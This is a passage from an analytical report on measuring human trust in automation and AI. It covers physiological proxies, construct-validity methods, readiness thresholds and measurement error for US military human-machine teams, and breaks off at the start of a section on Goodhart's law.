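The sensors were less successful. The simulator's metal shell blocked the signal from the wristbands, and the experimenters made some mistakes, so only heart data from the pilots was usable. Scielzo and Lin compared pilots' heart rates within 30 seconds of learning whether a decision had been right with their heart rates at other times. The averages differed by 0.02 on a logarithmic scale, which is small compared with the standard deviation of about 0.28. They call this a preliminary relationship between heart rate and trust. However, they did not compare moments of high trust with moments of low trust, so the difference could as easily come from surprise or physical activity. They also did not fit a model that predicts trust.

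### What the labels limit

A model fitted to trust ratings can at best be shown to predict those ratings. How well it tracks the attitude behind them depends on how well the ratings measure that attitude and on which part of the ratings the model predicts.

The Q² of 0.64 in the satellite study corresponds to a correlation of about 0.8 (the square root of 0.64) between the model's estimates and the slider. The correlation could be somewhat higher, because consistently overestimating or underestimating lowers Q² but not the correlation. Nobody knows how strongly the slider correlates with the attitude, but we can suppose it is 0.7.

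It is tempting to multiply 0.8 by 0.7 and say that the estimates correlate with the attitude at 0.56. To see why this is only one possibility, put all three quantities on a scale with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The estimate and the attitude can each be written as a part that follows the slider and a remainder that is uncorrelated with it:

estimate = 0.8 × slider + 0.6 × u

attitude = 0.7 × slider + 0.71 × v

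The remainders u and v also have a standard deviation of 1. The weights 0.6 and 0.71 are √(1 − 0.8²) and √(1 − 0.7²), which keep the total variance at 1. Multiplying the two lines together and averaging gives:

correlation of estimate and attitude = 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.71 × (correlation of u and v)

= 0.56 + 0.43 × (correlation of u and v)

The slider data contain no information about how u and v are related. Their correlation could be anything from -1 to 1, so the correlation between the estimate and the attitude could be anything from about 0.13 to 0.99. For any two correlations a and b, the limits are:

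ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

The top of the range is possible if the slider's errors are mostly random. A model fitted to many ratings can average out random errors and may then track the attitude better than any single rating.

The estimate's correlation with trust would be at the bottom of the range, 0.13, only if the ratings contained a systematic error that the sensors detect well, such as irritation at a heavy workload. The estimate would then correlate at 0.99 with the part of the ratings that isn't trust, and the Q² would still be 0.64.

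The slider's correlation with the attitude, assumed here to be 0.7, could be higher or lower. Rindfuss and colleagues report an adjusted R² of 0.72 between the slider and the twelve-item checklist, which would be a correlation of about 0.85. Scielzo and Lin found a correlation of 0.59 between their momentary ratings and a version of the Trust Perception Scale. These figures compare one self-report with another, and the same bias could affect both reports. If the slider's correlation with the attitude were below 0.6, the lower limit for the satellite model would be negative. The EEG model's correlation with the ratings was only 0.60, so its lower limit is about -0.15 even when the slider's correlation is 0.7.

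### What a model could learn instead of trust

In *Psychophysiological Modelling of Trust in Technology* (2021), Ajenaghughrure, Sousa and Lamas trained a classifier to estimate trust from EEG, but it may have detected hand movements instead. They had 31 people ride in a simulated self-driving car and labelled an encounter with an obstacle as low trust if the person moved the joystick. The classifier used EEG from the four seconds after the obstacle appeared and was right about 80% of the time. But people who moved the joystick did so after four seconds on average, so many of the low-trust recordings included a hand movement or the preparation for one.

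In the satellite study, a model could do well by learning how long the participant had been working. Ratings may drift over a session as participants get to know the system, while their skin conductance and brain rhythms drift as they get tired or bored. Rindfuss and colleagues included the trial number as a candidate input to help separate the effects of time from the sensors' contribution, but any accuracy from the trial number still counts towards the Q². Comparing the full model with one that has only the trial number and the time within the trial would show how much the sensors add.

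Machine errors are a more subtle problem because they do lower trust. Suppose a participant notices an error, her pupils widen, she clicks to disagree, and her next rating is lower. A model could learn to detect the error from her reaction and predict a lower rating. It would then underestimate the trust of an operator who reacts to an error but trusts the machine as much as before because she had expected the error.

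A model without sensors would be a useful comparison here too. Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, describe one by John Lee and Neville Moray, whose participants ran a simulated juice-pasteurising plant and rated their trust after each of 60 trials. In simplified form:

trust now = φ × trust last time + effects of recent performance + effects of recent faults + noise

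All the terms on the right side of the equation come from the machine's own records, except the earlier trust rating and the noise. If adding bodily signals to such an equation doesn't improve its trust estimates, there is little reason to make operators wear the sensors. Comparing estimates with and without these signals is especially important for models like *PPTP* (2025), which combines bodily signals with information about performance in human-robot work.

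Workload is probably the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. Rindfuss and colleagues accept that the time participants spent on the map cannot be separated from workload. Richardson and colleagues used bodily signals to predict ratings of trust, workload (Q² = 0.46) and situation awareness, which is how well people understood what was going on (Q² = 0.74). These results do not show whether the trust model responds to anything that the other two models do not.

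Testing a model on people left out of its training data shows whether it depends on knowing each person's habits, but not whether it has learned to detect workload or errors instead of trust, because those affect new people too. A new task is a stronger test, because a model fitted to the satellite task that also predicted trust in a drone or a robot arm would be less likely to depend on the details of one display. Rindfuss and colleagues argue that their model's accuracy makes it useful in other settings, but they tested it in only one, and several of its features, such as the share of satellite labels reopened, have no obvious equivalent elsewhere.

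Researchers can test directly whether a model responds to workload by varying workload while holding the machine's reliability constant. For example, the satellite system could be right 84% of the time throughout, with a much busier map in half of the trials. If the model's estimates fell in the busy trials while the slider ratings stayed the same, the model would be responding to workload. If both fell, the result would be ambiguous, because workload might have lowered trust or only the ratings. Researchers should therefore also vary reliability while holding workload constant. Once participants notice the change in reliability, the estimates should change if the model tracks trust but not if it tracks only workload. Scielzo and Lin's missions varied accuracy and workload in roughly this way, so a similar experiment with working sensors could provide the test.

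## What would show that a measure captures trust

Researchers who want to know whether a model has learned trust or workload face an old problem in psychology, which is how to test a measure without a perfect standard to compare it with. An engineer can check a scale with a known weight, but there is no known amount of trust to check a trust measure against. Much of the theory on this problem dates from the 1950s, when psychologists were trying to decide what their tests of personality and intelligence measured. Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers have applied this theory, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are.

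### A network of predictions

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) begins with an employer who gives job applicants a test with blocks. She can compare their scores with how well they later do the job, and she need not care what the test measures, because she wants to predict job performance. Construct validity matters when no criterion of this kind is fully adequate. Trust is such a case, because checking a slider against a questionnaire leaves open what the questionnaire measures.

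In one of their examples, a test correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. If the test is only meant to predict sweating, the correlation needs no interpretation. But if someone claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, there are rival explanations. For example, it might measure academic ambition, because ambitious students would also sweat. The anxiety claim becomes more believable if high scorers also seem tense to their friends and think less clearly under electric shocks, and if scores are unrelated to social class or career aims.

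A nomological network, as Cronbach and Meehl use the term, is the set of laws that connect a construct to other constructs and to observations. Lee and See's model and Mayer's model supply much of this network for trust. An operator's trust should rise as she sees the machine succeed and fall after errors she did not expect. As her trust rises, she should depend on the machine more, if her workload and self-confidence stay the same. Warming the room should not change her trust. A skin measure of trust has to fit all of these predictions, so its readings must not change just because the room is warmer.

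If a prediction fails, the measure, the theory or the experiment may be at fault. Stites and colleagues failed to replicate the link between trust and an early brain response to errors, possibly because the response does not reflect trust, because trust does not make errors more striking, or because watching letters on a screen involved too little trust. A researcher who likes the measure can always blame the theory or the experiment, so Cronbach and Meehl require new data to test any revised theory. They write that until there is good evidence for a test, its user has "no justification for employing the test as a basis for terminal decisions".

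Researchers also have to agree on what trust means. *Foundational concepts in person-machine teaming* (2023) argues that engineers often replace vulnerability, which is part of the usual definitions of trust between people, with risk or uncertainty, because these are easier to express as probabilities. It suggests replacing "trust" with "vulnerability" in a sentence and checking whether the sentence still holds. If vulnerability is essential to trust, the letter task results are weak evidence about trust, because participants had nothing to lose.

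A proxy can become better than its reference measure. People first judged temperature by touch, and mercury thermometers roughly agreed with them. But observers agreed more closely on the mercury readings than on how hot things felt, and melting points turned out to be nearly constant on the new scale. Physicists later explained why mercury expands, and nobody now checks a thermometer by touch. A bodily measure of trust could likewise replace the questionnaire that researchers first fitted it to, but it would have to fit the network more consistently than the ratings do, for example by better predicting how operators respond to errors in several tasks. None of the proxies described so far has done this.

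### Agreement that is specific to trust

A score depends on the method of measurement as well as on the thing measured. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) illustrates this with a 1934 study of schoolchildren. Classmates' ratings of courtesy, honesty, poise and drive at school correlated with one another at 0.63 to 0.78, but each rating correlated with a word-association test of the same trait at only 0.10 to 0.16. The classmates were probably reporting a general impression of each child more than four separate traits.

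Campbell and Fiske therefore ask for two kinds of evidence. Convergent evidence is agreement between different methods of measuring the same thing. Discriminant evidence is a lack of agreement between measures of different things. To get both, a researcher has to measure at least two things, each by at least two methods, and put all the correlations in one table.

Suppose a researcher measures trust in 100 operators with a questionnaire and with skin conductance, and measures their workload in the same two ways. She uses brief rises in conductance after the machine's outputs to measure trust, and the average level of conductance to measure workload. The table shows invented results. It omits the signs of the correlations because high conductance is supposed to mean low trust but high workload. The numbers in brackets are reliabilities, or how consistent each measure is.

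| | Rated trust | Rated workload | Skin "trust" | Skin "workload" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated trust | (0.90) | | | |
| Rated workload | 0.30 | (0.90) | | |
| Skin "trust" | 0.20 | 0.50 | (0.80) | |
| Skin "workload" | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.70 | (0.80) |

The correlation of 0.20 between skin "trust" and rated trust is just significant with 100 people, so if the researcher had measured only trust, she might have reported a physiological sign of it. But a measure should correlate more strongly with another measure of the same thing than with a measure of something else taken by a different method. Skin "trust" fails this test because it correlates at 0.50 with rated workload. Campbell and Fiske note that the requirement may seem obvious, yet published measures often fail it. The skin measure of workload passes, because it correlates at 0.55 with rated workload, which is higher than both the 0.50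 for skin "trust" with rated workload and the 0.15 for skin workload with rated trust.

They also want two measures of the same thing to agree more than measures of different things that share a method. This requirement is harder to meet, and they expected most measures to fail it. Here even the skin measure of workload fails, because it correlates more strongly with the other skin measure, at 0.70, than with the other measure of workload. Finally, the constructs should be related in the same pattern with every method, but checking this properly takes at least three constructs.

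Workload could explain most of the 0.20. If it were the only connection between skin "trust" and rated trust, they would correlate at 0.30 × 0.50, or 0.15. Holding rated workload constant leaves a correlation of:

(0.20 − 0.30 × 0.50) / √((1 − 0.30²) × (1 − 0.50²)) ≈ 0.06

Random error in the measures does not explain the gap between the 0.20 and the 0.50. Dividing each correlation by √(0.90 × 0.80) to correct for this error raises them to 0.24 and 0.59. Marsh et al. have extended Campbell and Fiske's framework with latent correlations, which account for this error within a statistical model.

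Cronbach and Meehl suggest putting limits on how much of a measure's variation the construct explains. If trust is by definition independent of workload, the correlation of 0.50 with workload means that at least 25% of the variation in skin "trust" is irrelevant to trust. The correlation of 0.20 with the ratings tentatively suggests that at least 4% is relevant. The true share would then be between 4% and 75%, and even the 4% is doubtful if workload affects the ratings too.

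These comparisons need far more people than most physiological studies have had. With 12 people, the 95% confidence interval would run from about -0.42 to 0.69 for the correlation of 0.20 and from about -0.10 to 0.83 for the correlation of 0.50, so the researcher could not tell which true correlation was larger.

A measure that passes the comparison with workload might still reflect something other than trust. Campbell and Fiske point out that a researcher can distinguish a measure only from the alternatives she has included, so studies of trust should also include surprise and self-confidence. Walker and colleagues propose another construct worth adding, perceived behavioural control over automation, which includes a driver's expectation that she can take back control if she needs to. A driver who is sure of this may sit back calmly even if she only partly trusts the car.

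Some experiments have already produced the necessary data. Richardson and colleagues, for example, used bodily signals to predict trust ratings with one model and workload ratings with another. Correlating the trust model's estimates with the workload ratings, and vice versa, would show how well the models distinguish trust from workload.

### What makes the score change

*The concept of validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) defines validity by causation rather than correlation. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the test results. By this standard, a trust proxy is valid only if trust exists and changes in trust change the proxy's reading.

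A measure can correlate with trust without capturing it. For example, a questionnaire might ask only how accurate a machine is. Its scores may correlate strongly with trust, but they come from a belief that is one of trust's causes. Similarly, the number of cigarettes someone has smoked predicts lung damage without measuring it. The questionnaire would measure trust only if trust also affected the answers, as it might if people who like a machine overestimate its accuracy.

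To defend a skin measure on causal grounds, a researcher would have to explain how distrust causes sweating and test each step. The most direct experiment would change only trust, by giving two groups different descriptions of the same machine. If the groups' skin responses differed, trust would be a plausible cause.

The researcher would still need to know whether the accounts had changed anyone's trust. De Visser and colleagues told participants that either experts or novices had built an algorithm, and the participants' brain responses did not differ. This result is evidence against the brain measure only if participants believed what they were told and it affected their trust. To find out, the researcher needs another measure of trust, usually a questionnaire. A researcher who uses the causal definition therefore still needs a network of evidence.

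It is also quite permissive. If distrust raises skin conductance slightly and heat raises it a lot, skin conductance still meets both conditions. Dependence meets them too if trust has some effect on it. Such measures could be valid in this sense and still be nearly useless for telling whether a particular operator trusts a machine.

### Three claims about a proxy

Research on trust proxies often treats three claims as one, though each needs different evidence. A study may show that a signal correlates with trust ratings, describe the signal as a measure of trust, and then recommend it for preventing accidents.

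| Claim | Evidence for it | What is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| The proxy correlates with trust | Agreement with trust ratings in new people and new tasks | Agreement in the data used to choose the proxy |
| The proxy predicts a useful outcome | Correct predictions of the outcome, such as missed machine errors, that improve on what the organisation already knows | A high correlation with trust ratings |
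| The proxy is trust | Agreement with other measures of trust, less agreement with measures of other things, and changes in the proxy when only trust changes | Accurate prediction of either ratings or outcomes |

"The proxy is trust" has to mean that people can treat a sensor reading as a measurement of trust, because the reading itself is not an attitude such as trust.

Each claim can be true without the others. Lack of sleep might predict missed errors without having anything to do with trust. Beliefs about accuracy may correlate with trust without being trust. Even a perfect measure of trust could predict what operators do poorly, since trust and dependence correlated at only about 0.15 on average in Patton's review.

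The difference between predicting an outcome and measuring trust matters when someone wants to change the outcome. Suppose a sensor correctly predicts that an operator is about to miss one of the machine's errors. If she trusts the machine too much, a warning about its weaknesses may help. If she is overloaded, the warning gives her one more thing to read, and taking a task away would be better. The prediction is the same in both cases, so its accuracy does not help the supervisor choose.

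### Combining several measures

Because each measure has weaknesses, researchers often use several together. *Human-Autonomy Teaming Trust Toolkit (HAT3) Executive Summary* (Neubauer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) describes software that the US Army Research Laboratory built for this purpose. The toolkit is meant to cover questionnaires, communication, heart and breathing signals, behaviour such as eye movements, and facial expressions, but version 1.0 has modules for only the first two. Its intended users include vehicle commanders as well as researchers.

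The questionnaire module offers about 40 self-report options and displays each person's score over time, with green for high trust, yellow to orange for medium and red for low. This colour scheme makes high trust look good even when it is unwarranted. Neubauer and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say a later module for recommending interventions may need to use red for trust that is too high or too low.

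The communication module records who speaks to whom and how much, maps the network of contacts, and counts categories of words. The laboratory's earlier research suggested that such data can indicate trust and cohesion in a team. But how much people talk also depends on their job. Neubauer and colleagues suggest that when two members of a simulated crew talk more than the others, the two are probably closer to the main task, like gunners during a defence. People also talk differently to machines. *Foundational concepts in person-machine teaming* describes an experiment by Walliser and colleagues in which participants sent as many task-related messages to an autonomous partner as to a human one, but sent acknowledgements only to the human. A low rate of acknowledgements would therefore be poor evidence that a crew distrusts its robot.

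Combining measures helps most if different things disturb them. Suppose that each measure reflects trust with a weight of 0.3 and workload with a weight of 0.5, and that the rest is independent noise. Trust and workload are unrelated, and everything has a standard deviation of 1. Averaging the measures gives:

| Measures averaged | Correlation with trust | Correlation with workload |
|---|---|---|
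| 1 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| A very large number | 0.51 | 0.86 |

The average is a better measure of trust than any single signal, but it is an even better measure of workload. If each signal were instead affected by its own disturbance of the same size, the average of four signals would correlate at 0.53 with trust, and adding more signals would bring the correlation close to 1.

Campbell and Fiske also favoured using several methods, but they wanted researchers to measure rival constructs too. The Army's toolkit could supply some of those measures, because it includes questionnaires on stress, simulator sickness and team cohesion. With enough crews, researchers could use it to find out which of its trust measures agree because they capture trust, and not because they pick up something else, such as stress.

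### Calling it reliance, or asking only for prediction

Another option is to keep behavioural measures but stop calling them trust. A compliance rate then describes only what an operator did, with no claim about a hidden quantity behind it. Campbell and Fiske quote a strict version of this view from the physicist Percy Bridgman, who thought each set of measuring operations should have its own name. The approach works well for an organisation that wants to know how people use a particular machine in a particular task.

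Cronbach and Meehl argue that people who use tests in practice need general constructs because they have to predict what will happen in new situations. An operator's compliance with a satellite classifier does little to predict how she will treat a drone unless something carries over from one to the other. Trust might, but Lee and See's point that trust is specific to a goal suggests that it will not always carry over very far.

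An organisation could also accept any measure that predicts well, whatever it reflects. This is how Cronbach and Meehl's employer uses the block test, and it is reasonable if the organisation tests the prediction it cares about, such as whether operators will miss errors. Training a model to predict trust ratings does not test this. Even a good predictor of missed errors may fail when conditions change. If it works by detecting workload, it may miss an overtrusting operator on a quiet night shift. People may also change their behaviour once they know what the organisation is measuring. "Error-risk score" would be a more accurate name than "trust score" for a measure that predicts missed errors, and would make it easier to notice when someone uses it for an untested purpose.

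### Trust as a relation

Some researchers think that a trust score for one person misses much of what matters. The National Academies' *Trusting AI Teammates* (2022), a chapter of *Human-AI Teaming*, draws on a model by Erin Chiou and John Lee in which trust develops through repeated exchanges between a person and a machine. The machine's response affects the person's next decision, and the situation determines what each has to gain or lose. Chiou and Lee regard supporting this process as a better design goal than maximising or calibrating trust.

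They describe situations with a table of choices and outcomes. Suppose an operator's unit and another unit, whose drones an AI system manages, can each lend the other a drone or keep it. The invented numbers show how many survivors each unit finds, with the operator's unit first.

| | AI system lends | AI system keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Operator lends | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| Operator keeps | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

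The operator's unit finds two more survivors if she keeps her drone, whatever the AI system does. But the two units find 12 in total if both lend and only six if both keep. Lending is therefore cooperation, which means giving up an individual benefit for the team. If each unit found nine when both lent, the operator would do best to lend whenever she expected the AI system to lend. That would be closer to coordination, where the main difficulty is matching the other party's choice. Lending could reflect trust in both cases, but only the original case requires her to give something up even if the AI system also lends.

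The National Academies committee recommends measuring cooperation as well as reliance and compliance. One way to measure cooperation is a strain test, in which a team member can help a teammate by acting against her own interests. Like other behaviour, helping can have causes besides trust. For example, an operator might lend her drone to another unit searching for survivors because she was ordered to, or because she cares about the survivors and does not mind which unit finds them.

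Matthew Johnson and Jeffrey Bradshaw's work on interdependence adds the idea of directability, the ability to influence others' behaviour and be influenced in turn. If one operator can redirect a drone in flight and another cannot, the second takes a bigger risk by delegating the same task. The two operators could therefore delegate equally often while trusting the drone to different degrees.

These arguments show that a score is hard to interpret without knowing the machine, the stakes and the history of the team, but not that one person's trust is impossible to measure. Trust is still that person's attitude under Lee and See's definition, even if a relationship produced it and it changes with every exchange. A team of several people and machines would need several scores, since a gunner may trust a robot that the driver does not.

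Relational measures also need validation. In *Validating a Contextual Trust Assessment Instrument for AI-Embedded Systems*, Lee, Chiou and colleagues (2025) object that traditional measures treat trust as one-way and cover a single context. They are testing responsivity, or how well the machine adapts to the person and the situation, as a signal that could unify trust measurement. Responsivity may well be a cause of trust, but then it would have the same weakness as beliefs about accuracy, because an operator can work with a responsive machine and still distrust it.

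### When measures disagree

A questionnaire about an attitude and a count of accepted labels can give different results even when both are accurate. Lee and See's theory predicts the low correlation between them, but that correlation is a problem for anyone who calls both measures trust.

Disagreement between two measures that are supposed to capture the same thing is more worrying. Campbell and Fiske list three possibilities: neither method works, one of them measures something else, or the trait is not a single thing. Kohn and colleagues lean towards the last for trust, and suggest that some results are inconsistent because a measure captures a different facet of trust from the one the researcher intended. A widely used scheme that Walker and colleagues discuss separates a person's general tendency to trust, their trust in a particular situation, and the trust they have learned from experience.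 A slider rating of trust at the current moment could fall after an error while a questionnaire score for the system as a whole hardly changes.

Researchers could explain any disagreement between measures by saying that trust has several parts, so that explanation needs evidence of its own. If one measure is wrong, the others should still agree among themselves, and the odd one may correlate with something else, such as workload. If trust does have separate parts, each should show up in more than one kind of measure and have its own causes or effects. Sato and colleagues found that only performance-based trust was linked to gaze, which is a little evidence for separate parts.

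The same reasoning could help settle whether trust and distrust are separate. The wording of the twelve-item checklist could explain its two factors, so researchers need evidence other than agreement with statements. They could let operators hand tasks to a machine and check its work, while keeping workload and the time and effort of checking the same for everyone. If the trust items mainly predicted handing over and the distrust items mainly predicted checking, wording alone would not explain the distinction. If both sets of items predicted both behaviours about equally well, one dimension would probably be enough.

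## Using a trust metric to decide that a team is ready

Operational readiness is a judgement that a human-machine team is fit for real operations. A threshold turns a measurement into such a judgement, because the team passes on one side of a chosen value and fails on the other. Even with a perfectly valid measure of trust, an air force would have to decide which score is good enough and find out whether operators with that score do the job better.

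The US Air Force has a practical interest in this. *Will airmen trust AI?* (Tucker, 2026) reports that getting leaders and operators comfortable with AI agents will take new doctrine, training and permissions. In a panel on drone defence at an Air Force conference in September 2026, Michael Hiatt, chief technology officer of the weapons company Epirus, said that trust in the system is crucial when an airman has only seconds to respond (Barrett, 2026, *'It's not science fiction'*). Hiatt, who was also promoting his company's weapons, expects people to start inside the decision loop and eventually move outside it. Two months earlier, former Air Force secretary Frank Kendall discussed the semi-autonomous aircraft that are meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. He thinks simulations and exercises will be key to boosting operators' trust in them (Stassis, 2026, *Trust between operators, CCAs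 starts with simulations*).

These speakers want more trust. But before the Air Force can use trust as a test of readiness, it needs to know whether its operators would perform better if they trusted the machines more.

### What official bodies ask for

*Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation* (Wojton, Vickers and colleagues, 2021) is guidance for US defence evaluators, written on the premise that human-machine teams had never undergone test and evaluation. The Department of Defense has since set up a research centre on trust and issued several documents on testing AI.

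The Army surveyed its soldiers for a research centre, the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE). The Department of Defense launched CaTE jointly with Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. According to the university's *SEI and DOD Center To Ensure Trustworthiness in AI Systems*, the centre's mandate is to develop standards and methods for assuring AI systems, and measures of calibrated trust. When the university published this in April 2024, measuring calibrated trust in AI had no established standards.

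CaTE's guidance since then has mostly dealt with the machine. Mellinger, Brooks and colleagues' (2025) guidebook on developing and testing lethal autonomous weapons that use machine learning covers both operators' trust and the system's trustworthiness. *CaTE Data Curation for Trustworthy AI* (Clemens-Sewall, Cervantes and colleagues, 2025) explains how developers can prepare data to make a system more trustworthy. Work on measuring operators' trust was less advanced. The Army's survey could not yet support a pass mark, because it did not clearly measure trust and because Mezzacappa and colleagues were still analysing their data in 2025 and depended on future funding to finish interpreting them.

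The Department of Defense's manuals set out what testers must do, and its guidebooks describe how to do it (CSIAC, 2025). The main requirements for AI are in the department's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational testing. This testing examines whether a system works for its real users in realistic conditions. Testers must evaluate "the existence of confidence between the user and the DoD system", whether users can predict and interpret what the system does, and whether they can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. Each programme also needs a strategy for evaluating human-machine teaming and a plan for spotting changes that call for more testing. The manual mentions physiological assessments of operators only as a way to inform the system's development.

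The manual doesn't set a numerical threshold for trust or confidence or prescribe a questionnaire, so one programme could interview its operators while another gives them the twelve-item checklist. The manual also excludes generative AI until test procedures for it mature. This is a large gap for an air force that wants to use AI agents, since most current agents use generative models.

Two Department of Defense guidebooks give trust more attention. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) includes calibrated trust and human-machine teaming among the areas where early testing is critical to avoid costly rework. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers machines that act physically, such as drones, but not decision aids like the satellite classifier. It treats a system's trustworthiness as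 more objectively measurable than a person's trust, and describes the department's measures of human-autonomy teaming as not yet "comprehensive or mature".

The same guidebook gives a reason to keep numerical thresholds out of policy. The department recommends that policy specify outcomes, decisions and processes, because advances in technology soon make specific metrics obsolete. Its example is the directive on autonomous weapons, which requires senior officials to review certain systems that select and engage targets. The department wrote the directive in 2012 and had to change little in the 2023 update, despite a decade of progress in AI. A minimum score on a particular questionnaire would probably not have lasted as well.

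The European Defence Agency has its own guidance, including an annex on human factors. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society also published a general scale of human readiness levels as a standard in 2021. It rates a system from 1 to 9 by how far its developers have designed and tested it for the people who will use it. A system reaches level 7, for instance, only after its developers have tested it with representative users in an operational environment. None of the levels is defined by a trust score. The scale also rates the design and not the crew, so a new operator may trust a level 9 machine far too much.

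*Developing AI Trust* (Razin and Alexander, 2024) cites research in which users could not establish trust in a system that performed below a certain level, somewhere between 70% and 85% depending on the task. (Razin works at the Institute for Defense Analyses and Alexander at the Pentagon's operational test office.) This is a threshold for the machine's performance rather than for trust. It describes when people start to trust a machine and can't be used to determine how much they should.

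### Where to put the cut

Anyone who sets a threshold has to choose a metric and a cutoff, decide how much measurement error to allow for, and weigh the consequences of passing an unready team against those of failing a ready one.

The metric should predict what the commander cares about, such as whether operators will catch the machine's errors and use its good output. The cutoff score should be based on data about that same outcome. A tester could give the questionnaire to a large group of operators, measure how well they work with the machine, and look for a score that separates good performance from bad. The middle of the scale is a poor cutoff because people tend to give positive ratings. The group's average is also a poor cutoff because it would fail about half of any group, however good its members were. A cutoff also applies only to the questionnaire it was set for, because the same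 machine can score quite differently on another, as the phone-plan assistant did.

The costs determine how sure the commander needs to be. If p is the probability that a team with a given score is unready, the commander should approve it when:

p × cost of fielding an unready team < (1 − p) × cost of holding back a ready team

If fielding an unready team is nine times as bad as holding back a ready one, the commander should approve only teams whose probability of being unready is below 10%. If the unit is under attack and has no other defence, the two errors may be equally bad, and the limit rises to 50%. The same trust score could therefore justify different decisions in different situations. To use this rule, the commander has to know how the probability of being unready varies with the score, and nobody has published the data needed to estimate that for a trust questionnaire and a military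 team.

### The error in one person's score

Suppose that the cut is 5.0 on a seven-point scale and an operator scores 5.3. Scores in her group have a standard deviation of 1.0, and the questionnaire's reliability is 0.8, which means that 20% of the variation in scores is random error. The standard error of measurement is the typical size of that error in one person's score:

standard error = standard deviation × √(1 − reliability) = 1.0 × √0.2 ≈ 0.45

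A 95% range extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score:

5.3 ± 1.96 × 0.45 ≈ 4.4 to 6.2

The cut of 5.0 is well inside this range. If her true score is equally likely to be above or below 5.3, there is about a 25% chance that it is below 5.0. The chance is higher if her group averages 4.5, because a score well above the average is more likely to have been raised by random error. In that case, the chance would be about 36% if scores are normally distributed.

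The tester could allow for measurement error by requiring a higher score. For 95% confidence that an operator's true score is at least 5.0, the pass mark would need to be about 5.7. But an operator whose true score is 5.5 would then fail about 70% of the time. Raising the pass mark reduces wrongful passes but increases wrongful failures, and lowering it does the reverse. To reduce both, the tester needs a more reliable measure, such as an average of scores from several occasions.

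The range also depends on which kind of reliability goes into the formula. Using the three-item S-TIAS's internal consistency of 0.97 would narrow it to about 5.0 to 5.6, but that figure reflects only how consistently people answer three similar questions on one occasion. A commander deciding about next month's mission needs to know how much scores vary from week to week, and that variation could be much larger. None of these ranges includes systematic error, such as bias from an operator answering to please her commander.

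### Why more trust is not always better

A minimum trust score can exclude teams that trust a machine too little, but not teams that trust it too much. Razin and Alexander describe a case of too much trust involving the Patriot air-defence system in the 2003 Iraq war. Patriot intercepted all nine ballistic missiles that it engaged, but it also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18C, killing three people. The operators had the time and the means to see that the tracks were not missiles and to stop the engagements. According to Razin and Alexander, the operators failed to do so because their training had taught them to trust the system and not to question it when it reported something unusual, though many other factors contributed. Crews trained this way would probably have met a minimum trust score.

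The target should instead be a band. Below it, operators waste good output, and above it they miss errors. Where the band lies depends on how reliable the machine is and what is at stake. A simple rule for when to check a label shows why. Checking is worthwhile if:

probability that the label is wrong × cost of acting on a wrong label > cost of checking

The table applies the rule to the satellite system, with invented costs and on the assumption that a check always reveals the truth.

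| Situation | Probability of error | Cost of a wrong label | Expected cost of not checking | Cost of checking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance, current software | 16% | 20 | 3.2 | 2 | Check |
| Surveillance, improved software | 5% | 20 | 1.0 | 2 | Accept |
| Choosing strike targets, improved software | 5% | 1,000 | 50 | 2 | Check |

An operator who accepts labels without checking them relies on the machine too much with the current software, about the right amount after the update, and too much when the labels are used to choose strike targets. Her attitude and her questionnaire score could be the same in all three situations. A band of acceptable scores that suited the current software would therefore be too low after the update, and one that suited surveillance would be wrong for choosing strike targets.

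Small changes in the mission may matter too. *A New Test Evaluation Regime Human AI Systems* (Singh, 2025) compared several ways of combining people and AI in a simulation involving roadside bombs. Enlarging the map without changing the density of bombs greatly changed how well some arrangements did compared with the others. A band derived from operators on the small map might not hold on the large one.

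Razin and Alexander argue that testers need to reassess trust repeatedly while a system is in service, because its software may learn or drift and because tactics change. Each significant update could therefore require new data on which trust scores go with good performance. A programme that updates its software every few weeks might never have a current threshold.

Measurement error is also a bigger problem for a band than for a minimum. Suppose the band runs from 4.5 to 5.5 and an operator's true score is 5.0, in the middle. With a standard error of 0.45, she would still score outside the band about 26% of the time. The tester could widen the band, but would then pass more people whose trust really is too high or too low.

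### What a passing score predicts

A perfectly reliable trust score would still be of little use for choosing operators if it did not predict how they behave. Patton's average correlation between trust and dependence was 0.15. If both are normally distributed, the share of people above the median on trust who are also above the median on dependence is:

1/2 + arcsin(0.15)/π ≈ 0.55

With 200 operators, the expected numbers are:

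| | Above median on dependence | Below median on dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Above median on trust | 55 | 45 |
| Below median on trust | 45 | 55 |

If a commander needs 100 operators who will use the machine and chooses those with the highest trust scores, about 55 of them will depend on it more than most operators do. Choosing at random would give about 50. To get 90, the correlation between trust scores and dependence on the machine would have to be about 0.95.

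Even those 55 may not be the people the commander wants, because they include operators who accept the machine's mistakes along with its good output. Trust scores could be used to select for appropriate reliance only if the two were correlated, and the correlation could be positive or negative. Trusting operators may do better than sceptics when the machine is nearly always right, and worse when it is poor.

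The average of 0.15 covers many tasks and questionnaires, so a particular trust measure could do better for a particular system. An organisation that wants to use such a measure would have to show this with its own operators.

### When the score becomes a target

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is commonly worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The Department of Defense quotes this wording in its guidebook on autonomous systems. People who are rewarded for a higher score look for the easiest way to raise it, which may not improve what the score was meant to measure.

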